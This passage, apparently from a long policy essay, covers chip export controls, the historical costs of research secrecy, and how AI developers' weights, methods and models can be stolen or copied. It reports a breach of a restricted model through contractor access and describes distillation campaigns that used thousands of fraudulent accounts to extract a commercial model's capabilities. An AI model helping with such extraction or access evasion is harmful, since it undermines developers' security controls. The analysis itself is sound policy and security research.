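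SMIC makes these chips with DUV machines by printing a single layer in several passes. This takes more steps, and small alignment errors ruin more of the chips. SMIC had already made a simple 7-nanometre chip for bitcoin mining before the October 2022 controls, so the phone chip was not purely a response to them.

Lind and Mastanduno write that SMIC has made 5-nanometre chips this way, but the February 2024 newspaper report they cite described China only as close to doing so. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights examined a new Huawei phone chip and found that SMIC had made it with its most advanced process so far, which still packed in circuits less densely than TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Five years after losing TSMC as a supplier, Huawei therefore still could not get a Chinese-made chip that fully matched its 2020 phone chip, while TSMC had started making 2-nanometre chips.

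SMIC does not publish how many advanced chips it makes or what share of them work, so nobody outside the company can give reliable production figures for late 2026.

Not all of this lag comes from the controls. *Is China in a High-Tech, Low-Productivity Trap?* (Hammer and Yusuf, 2020) listed semiconductors among the core technologies in which China was already well behind, despite very large spending on research. Without controls, SMIC would probably still trail TSMC, but Huawei could have kept buying from TSMC.

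### Chinese work on extreme ultraviolet

SMIC can make only limited progress with repeated DUV printing, so the long-run effect of the controls depends heavily on whether China can build its own EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers had helped build it, partly by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and the team was struggling to match the extremely precise mirrors that ASML gets from the German company Zeiss.

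The Chinese government wanted the prototype to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Under either timeline, Chinese factories would not be using it in late 2026. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and China has not let outsiders test the machine.

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. China knows that the method works, can hire people who have used it and can buy some parts second-hand, so it should need less than ASML's 18 years. The MiG-15's engineers had the same kind of help, but a jet engine is far simpler than an EUV machine, which has more than 100,000 parts. Even if a Chinese machine makes a few working chips in 2028, it could take several more years to become reliable enough for a factory.

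### What happened to suppliers and research

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. It found that these suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. It found no evidence that they replaced this business with customers at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value altogether, and their profits and employment fell.

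The Chinese customers therefore had to find new suppliers, and the Chinese government pushed them towards domestic ones. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. China had wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls and announced major plans for it in 2006 and 2015. But its chipmakers had preferred foreign machines, which were better, and the controls gave them a commercial reason to buy Chinese ones, as the government wanted.

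Patents give some indication of what happened to research. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patenting in technologies restricted by American policy with patenting in unrestricted ones, before and after the restrictions. American applications for Chinese patents in the restricted fields fell by 12 to 40 per cent relative to the unrestricted fields, depending on the statistical method. Applications in China by Chinese inventors and by other foreigners did not fall significantly. But Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because they expected to sell less in America.

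These results suggest that less American technology reached China while research at home continued. They don't show that this research replaced what China had lost. An American company may also stop filing patents in China simply because it can no longer sell there, even if Chinese engineers can still read the patents it files elsewhere.

Chinese inventors may also depend less on American science than the policymakers behind the controls assume. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million scientific papers through the technical phrases they share. Earlier studies usually covered only Chinese inventions that also had American patent applications, which make up about 1 per cent of Chinese patents. The new method covers far more, but a shared phrase does not prove that an inventor used a particular paper. Scientific independence would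 also not by itself supply factories with the machines they need.

### How long delay and substitution take

Export controls can cause delays immediately. In 2020, they stopped Huawei from ordering chips from TSMC. Huawei took three years to release another advanced phone chip, and more than five to come close to the one it had lost. China has not been able to import EUV machines since 2019, so a working replacement in 2028–2030 would mean a delay of nine to eleven years, and large-scale production would take longer.

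A country can replace restricted imports faster if it already makes something similar. Chinese companies can supply much of the equipment for older types of chip, and each sale helps pay for work on better machines. The Soviet Union had almost no such process, because its factories had little reason to improve a machine for the next customer. Comparing two to five years in Soviet electronics with nine or more in Chinese lithography therefore does not show that today's controls are twice as effective. The EUV machine is exceptionally hard to build, but China is also much more likely than the Soviet Union was to develop its own supply, and would then no longer need to buy from ASML.

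## What secrecy costs the state that keeps it

Companies in the leading state lose customers because of export controls, and secrecy keeps useful information from the state's own scientists. A laboratory that can't see another's results may repeat the work or miss a mistake that an outsider would have caught. Secrecy doesn't extend the state's lead if it slows the state's own research as much as its rivals' research.

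### Inventions nobody could build on

The best measurements of this cost come from the United States in the Second World War. A law of July 1940 let the Patent Office withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret if publication might harm national defence. Gross (2022) studied the results in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one application in 25 overall and more than a third of those on radar. From 1941, anyone who disclosed such an invention risked two years in prison. The government cancelled most of the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

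Officials had picked out the more important inventions, so Gross could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. One comparison group was some 13,100 patents that officials had evaluated for secrecy but left open. He also used the common end date of secrecy, which meant that an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. If secrecy itself did harm, the older applications should have suffered more than the newer ones, each compared with open patents from the same year and field.

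Secrecy orders reduced follow-on invention among firms without government research contracts. Later patents were nearly 15 per cent more likely to cite a secret invention filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940. Patents that officials had evaluated but not made secret show no such pattern. The difference came mostly from citing inventions filed three or four years later and then faded, so Gross thinks the orders prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not permanently suppress the original ideas.

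Firms also moved out of the affected fields, and some stopped patenting. Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime applications were all made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent anything in 1946–50 than a firm that had hardly any made secret. Small firms and those without government contracts reacted most. Some firms may have kept inventing but avoided the Patent Office, though Gross would then have expected large firms to react more strongly than small ones. Secrecy also delayed products. Chemical terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing from Du Pont's catalogues of 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they appeared about as often as other new terms.

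Government contractors' secret patents show no detectable loss of citations. Contractors could ask permission to tell suppliers and other approved people about an invention, so much of the harm from secrecy may have come from isolating inventors from one another.

The secrecy orders seem to have kept technology out of public view. Gross traced 1,143 new words from wartime patent titles, and those from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945. This is little evidence of what foreign governments knew, because what their spies learned would not show up in American books. The total cost of secrecy is also uncertain, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

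### Security at the Manhattan Project

Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after 1945. According to Alex Wellerstein's 2021 book *Restricted Data*, the project's leaders wanted to keep the bomb secret from Germany, Japan and wartime allies such as the Soviet Union, to hide the project from Congress and the public, and to stop most of their own scientists from seeing it as a whole. They largely succeeded, except against the Soviet Union.

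General Groves worried that Congress would cut off his enormous budget, or investigate him after the war. He later testified that his security force had mainly tried to prevent leaks and indiscretions rather than root out disloyalty. This helps explain why the officers who read mail and listened to telephone calls at Los Alamos caught no spies, as Wellerstein points out. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared responsibility for catching spies.

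Telling each worker only what the job required also let mistakes go unnoticed. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit from Los Alamos, and Feynman then went to explain the physics to the engineers. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer insisted that scientists be able to discuss the whole problem. Open discussion helped them solve it but also gave Fuchs and Hall more to report.

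Stricter vetting would have kept talented people out of the Manhattan Project, because many of the best physicists of the time had left-wing views or communist friends. Army security officers wanted to refuse Oppenheimer a clearance, but Groves overruled them in July 1943. A rule against everyone with communist connections might have kept out Fuchs, who had been a party activist in Germany, but it would also have barred Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were Soviet spies, so a broad rule would have excluded mostly harmless people.

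### Qian Xuesen

The United States did drive out one of its leading rocket scientists, Qian Xuesen, a few years later. He had come from China as a student in 1935 and belonged to the group at the California Institute of Technology that founded the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question Wernher von Braun and other rocket engineers.

In 1950 the US government withdrew the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance because it believed he had been a communist in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him leave in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China. Nobody has proved that he spied. Dan Kimball,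 a former under secretary of the navy, later called his treatment the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

Qian became head of China's new missile research academy in 1956. Ten years later, China fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead. It is hard to say how many years he saved China, because the Soviet Union had also supplied missiles, drawings and advisers. The five-year wait had probably made some of his technical knowledge obsolete, but he still knew how to choose problems, train engineers and run a large programme.

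### Allies and the public

Allies that can't share results have to pay for the same work twice, as Britain and the United States did after Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear research in 1946. When the United States resumed sharing weapons designs in 1958, Britain adopted some American warheads in place of its own. The duplication had some value, since a second team can find a better method or catch an error, but the alliance got fewer new results from the same number of scientists.

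Secrecy also created legal problems between allies. Gross mentions that National Cash Register faced losing patent rights in Britain because an American secrecy order barred it from pursuing its application there.

The public can't judge a policy it doesn't know about, and sometimes elected politicians can't either. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of war spending, asked about some of the Manhattan Project's unexplained plants. The secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter, and Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. By then the government had spent most of the project's money. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Their report stayed secret for more than twenty years, so the public could not read their reasons for opposing the programme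 when Truman announced it.

### Why secrecy tends to last

Wellerstein argues that once a government has created the laws, offices and habits needed to keep secrets, they are hard to get rid of and tend to spread to new subjects. This is partly because an official may be blamed for releasing something harmful, while nobody notices an invention that secrecy prevented.

The wartime patent rules built in this bias. Any one of four agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree to lift the order, which took two to six months. One official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place. In 1951 Congress gave the Patent Office similar powers in peacetime, although each order now expires after a year unless an agency renews it. Two wartime patent applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

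The end of the war also showed that a government can quickly dismantle much of such a system. Officials gave the agencies 90 days to name the inventions that still needed protection and released the rest. By the end of 1945 fewer than 800 orders remained. Agencies now had to justify keeping an invention secret, instead of needing agreement to release it.

### The Corson panel

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from universities. A panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined this in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel found that the overall loss of technology was serious, but found no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. Legal equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade did more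 damage.

The panel thought Soviet secrecy was one reason the Soviet Union could make only limited military use of open American science. Soviet researchers could understand a new American result, but it might not reach weapons designers, who worked in separate, closed organisations. The panel worried more about practical know-how, which a foreign visitor could pick up by working in an American laboratory for a long time.

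It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of the National Academies' conditions. The technology had to be moving quickly from science to application, and it had to have a direct military use or involve production methods with both civilian and military uses. Transferring it would have to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon. The United States also had to be the only source, or the other sources had to be friendly countries with equally secure controls. Even then, research that did not need to be classified would face only limited restrictions, such as a 60-day government review of papers, with the final decision left to the university.

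The panel called its preferred strategy "security by accomplishment", meaning that a country stays ahead mainly by making faster progress. As an example, it credited the American lead in electronics to companies freely sharing information about the transistor in the early 1950s. A former university president led the panel, which may have inclined it towards openness, but President Reagan's government also adopted a similar rule for basic research in 1985.

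### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. It investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen, often over undisclosed Chinese connections rather than spying. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) reports that Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, spent 371 days under federal charges before prosecutors dropped the case. He later moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. The department ended the programme in February 2022. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) states that it had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China.

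More scientists of Chinese descent left the United States after the programme began. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and that departures rose by 75 per cent after 2018. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent.

The programme probably caused only part of this increase. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the source of these figures, found that returns to China were already rising steadily before 2018, as Chinese universities offered more money and prestige. If the 75 per cent compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018. At the earlier growth rate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, so roughly 800 of that year's departures were above the trend. The pandemic and anti-Asian hostility may account for some of those.

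Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. The sample was not random, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. However, the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese background who worked in the United States in 2019, and the newspaper World Journal (2026) reports that 87 were still there in 2025.

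Scientists who stayed may have become less productive. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began its own investigations of foreign ties in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018 the first group published 2.1 per cent less than expected, and citations of their work fell by about 10 per cent. The most affected fields also grew more slowly in China, so the investigations may have slowed research in both countries.

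*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison across more fields. After 2018, scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than comparable colleagues, and more of them changed subject or stopped publishing. Some of the lost funding may be due to scientists choosing not to apply.

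In January 2026, Congress dropped a proposal to revive the China Initiative. But that June, lawyers quoted in NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* said scrutiny had risen sharply again, with more civil enforcement and fewer criminal charges.

### The case for short, narrow secrecy

Defenders of secrecy accept that it has costs but argue that it can still be worthwhile if it delays a rival more than it slows the leader:

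change in the lead = follower's delay − leader's delay

If secrecy delays the follower by twelve months and the leader by four, the lead grows by eight months. Once the follower has found the same thing for itself, continued secrecy can only delay the leader further. Under the wartime patent rules, officials could therefore release an invention if the enemy already had something comparable.

To show that a particular secret was worth keeping, its defenders would need evidence that the rival did not already have it, that it concerned the rival's bottleneck, and that the leader's own researchers could still get the information or did not need it. Gross's results support keeping secrecy short and letting approved people share information, but he did not measure how much the secrecy orders delayed any foreign country.

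Early nuclear research offers defenders of secrecy one of their best examples. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard found that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish, but other physicists on the American project could use the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it would not work. The German project relied on heavy water instead, most of it from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. Publishing the American result might not have changed Germany's choice, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had suspected that impurities were to blame, and army officials seem to have decided that making pure enough graphite would cost too much.

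## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and what the thief still needs

An AI developer has far more to protect than Fermi and Szilard, who had one measurement of graphite. Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. Training gradually adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights afterwards has a copy of the model.

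A thief could take a model's weights, or the methods, data and code that produced them. It could also take the developer's chip designs or hire away its staff. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| What the thief takes | How portable it is | How quickly it loses value | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A large set of files, but easy to copy | Months, until a better model is available | Chips to run the model |
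| Training methods | Some fit into a conversation | Weeks to years | Compute, data and researchers to train a model |
| Data | Bulky, though the rules for selecting it are short | Slowly | Compute and a training method |
| Code | Easy to copy | A year or so, as machines change | Similar machines and engineers to adapt it |
| Chip designs | Easy to copy | A few years | A factory that can make the chips |
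| People | One at a time | Secrets fade in months, but judgement lasts | A laboratory with enough compute |

### Weights are the finished product

Soviet designers had a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945 but took four more years to build one, mainly because they lacked plutonium. A thief who stole an AI model's weights would have no such wait, because the developer has already done the expensive training. It would be as if Fuchs had sent Moscow a working bomb while the Americans kept theirs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the thief could run or adapt the model without doing any research of its own.

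The thief would still need chips to run a stolen model, though far fewer than to train one. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running one copy takes at least 15 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Serving millions of users would take many thousands of chips. Export controls on chips therefore do more to limit how much a thief can use a stolen model than to prevent its use entirely.

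A leak in 2023 showed how easily weights can spread. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February, and about a week later someone posted them online. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. But weights are worth stealing only if they are better than what the thief already has or can download. The leaked model lost most of its value within five months, because in July Meta released a better one, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

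Stolen weights also don't provide everything needed to build the next model. They reveal the model's architecture and some of the developer's other methods, but not the training data or the experiments that failed. A thief that learned nothing else would have one good model that was going out of date, much like the Soviet air force's copy of the B-29. The thief could use the model to help with its own research, or train another model on the stolen model's outputs. Training on outputs is called distillation, and it doesn't require stolen weights.

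### Methods, data, code and chips

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, use the term "algorithmic insights" for methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. A rival that had stolen this method before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. But the theft would not have given it a model, and it would still have needed the compute, data and engineers to train one.

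Even very valuable methods can be easy to steal. The transformer, which Google published in 2017, is the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It is simple enough that participants in RAND's workshop thought it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Rivals can also work out some methods for themselves, with help from what a developer reveals. The Bravo test helped Soviet physicists in much the same way. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, but kept the details secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method.

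Much training data comes from the public web, so the rules for choosing and cleaning it may be worth more than the text itself. Developers also pay experts to write examples and exercises, which keep their value longer than weights do because a good set of mathematics problems can train the next model too.

Code and chip designs are more like the bomb design. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, much of it written for particular machines. A Chinese company that stole a chip design might find that SMIC could not make the chip.

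### Ideas or scale

Spies should matter most when the leader's advantage rests on a few compact ideas, since these are the easiest to pass on. They should matter less if the advantage comes from scale, meaning larger models trained on more chips. In that case, AI may have no equivalent of the atomic bomb's implosion design, a secret whose theft would remove a major obstacle.

Growth rates give a rough idea of how much each contributes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, while the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Together these make a fifteenfold gain. Suppose that a follower improves at the same rate as the leader, but its methods are a year old and it has a tenth of the compute. Then:

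lag in years = log(3 × 10) ÷ log(15) ≈ 1.26

The follower is about 15 months behind. Stealing all the leader's methods would remove the 3 from the formula and cut the lag to about 10 months, but the follower would still be short of chips.

The threefold figure comes from models built between 2012 and 2023, before reasoning models. In experiments published in November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that most of the gain in those years came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, above all the transformer. A thief with few chips would therefore get less than the average gain from the best ideas.

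DeepSeek, the usual counterexample, had ideas that reduced the compute it needed, but it still needed a lot. Its models competed with leading American ones on several tests after reportedly using about a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

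The evidence from 2025 supports the argument for methods. The argument does not apply to weights, because they already contain the results of the leader's large-scale training. A thief therefore saves more by copying a model that cost more to train.

### People and tacit knowledge

AI researchers rely on judgement much as weapons designers do. They decide which of many experiments deserves scarce compute, which data to trust, and whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug. Researchers call this taste, and they learn it largely by working with people who already have it. Running one training job across thousands of chips also takes practical skill that papers rarely convey.

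A company can hire people who have the know-how that a spy can't copy. Pilz, Heim and Brown observed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that once developers stopped publishing their methods, improvements spread mainly through employees who changed companies. Some of these moves cross borders. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI.

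The need for tacit knowledge is probably a weaker barrier in AI than it was for Pakistan or Libya with centrifuges. Chinese companies already train models nearly as good as the best, so they can understand a stolen method and test it quickly. Their main constraint would be compute.

### How well developers protect themselves

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, became the standard reference for discussing the theft of model weights. It defined five security levels according to which attackers each level should usually stop.

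| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and a company's own staff |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3, which would not stop a determined state. This is an outside estimate, and companies publish too little about their security for anyone to check it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026, so the industry was still working out what that level would require.

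Companies have said more about their plans than their achievements. According to the essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and it did not seem on course to do so in time. Google DeepMind planned for level 4 at most, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI had not yet written its standard. The essay describes Anthropic's policy before the company rewrote it in February 2026.

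Methods are harder to protect than weights, because a company can keep weights on a few secure servers, but its researchers have to discuss methods with each other. In their 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to methods, with advice from 20 experts. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on travel, and some companies might need government help to reach them. These measures would have the same drawbacks as the Manhattan Project's secrecy.

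### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer involved chip designs and code rather than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

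While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." Zhisuan developed software for training AI models, but there is no public evidence that it built anything close to Google's system. To do that, it would have needed thousands of advanced chips and the engineers to run them.

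In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." But on 1 September he called the theft a systematic and brazen effort and sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. The usual range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

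The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three related firms. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, The Straits Times reported in *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). So far, the courts have treated the case as one employee's theft for his own business.

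### Whether a state has stolen frontier weights

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The known breaches are smaller. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. A company can cut off this kind of access, but it can't stop someone who has the weights from running the model.

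The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, the thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovers the loss may not want to announce it. The public did not learn about Theodore Hall's spying at Los Alamos until half a century later.

### What developers give away

A rival can learn a good deal from published methods without stealing anything, but American companies now publish much less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023.

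Most leading Chinese developers have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This brought them users and a reputation abroad. It also lets American companies study Chinese architectures, so knowledge flows both ways. But developers of open-weight models usually withhold their training data and code, so a rival can use the model but has only part of what it needs to reproduce it.

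In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed to restrict this channel. On 16 October the commerce ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export control list, with 14 banned outright and 26 needing a licence. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of a large model that met any one of three tests:

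- its training used at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten, on overall performance or on a narrower measure such as usage or training efficiency.

No released Chinese model was thought to have passed the first test by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of the compute it required. Only four passed the second test, but the third could cover many more, because rankings differ and the draft does not specify which ones count.

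The draft exempts anything already public, which gives companies a reason to publish new models before the rules take effect. Until then, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies, including the sale of a company to foreign owners. China had already forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore.

Another part of the draft would ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. In November the Bloomberg journalists Luz Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship without the weights. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company can't charge for a model that its customers run themselves. If other Chinese developers also withhold their weights, American developers will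 learn less from Chinese models, and Chinese developers will lose some of the foreign users they gained by releasing weights.

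## Copying an AI model through its outputs

A company that keeps its model's weights secret still has to sell the model's answers, and a rival can train its own model on those answers, a method called distillation. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from it the student.

### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it knows and then picks one. In the original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities. Training makes this quantity as small as possible at each position in the text:

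loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token *w* and q(w) is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two lists agree.

Companies that sell access to a model don't show customers these lists, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A customer sees only the token the model picked. Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 70 per cent and another 30 per cent. A single answer reveals only one word, but in a thousand answers to the same prompt the first will appear about 700 times. A student trained on all thousand ends up with roughly the teacher's probabilities. Developers who distil from purchased answers therefore want many of them.

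A typical project has five steps:

1. The developer chooses a skill, such as finding faults in computer code, and collects problems that require it.
2. It gives the problems to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It throws out answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly written.
4. It trains its own base model, which has already learned from a huge body of text, to predict the remaining answers.
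5. It improves the result with reinforcement learning.

Developers also use a stronger "teacher" model to clean their training data or to grade their own model's attempts at difficult problems, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

### What the student learns

A model's style is the easiest thing to copy from its outputs. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent about $500 on 52,000 answers from a version of GPT-3 and trained a small model, Alpaca, on them. Alpaca copied a chatbot's style much better than its abilities.

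A student model learns more from a teacher model's reasoning and answers than from its answers alone. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, it also trained several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on reasoning that R1 had generated. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

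| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the largest size by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher model. It scored 47 per cent on AIME, against 72.6 per cent for the distilled version, so learning from a strong teacher worked better at that size. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use all of its reasoning, whereas American developers now usually hide their models' reasoning from customers.

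A developer copying a model still needs a good base model, the compute to train it and its own methods. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that a developer cannot use distillation to steal a whole model, but can use it to speed up or skip some phases of training. Reinforcement learning is the hardest phase to skip, because the new model has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute.

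Choosing a teacher model is also difficult. Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model rather than the strongest one. Researchers have also seen student models get worse after training on a teacher's answers.

### Standard technique and alleged theft

Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading American developers, therefore separates authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The two can involve identical computation, but they differ in whether the owner of the teacher model allowed it.

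The main American developers forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. A company that ignores these terms breaks a contract, but whether it also steals anything is less clear. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune in June that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data this way might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. A court would then have to decide whether answers a company sells to customers can be secret.

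### The American accusations

Anthropic made the most detailed accusations. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running a larger campaign, using almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

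Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he estimated the size of the earlier campaigns. The last column applies his assumption to each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought | Tokens, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading | 1.5–4 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, vision | 34–85 |
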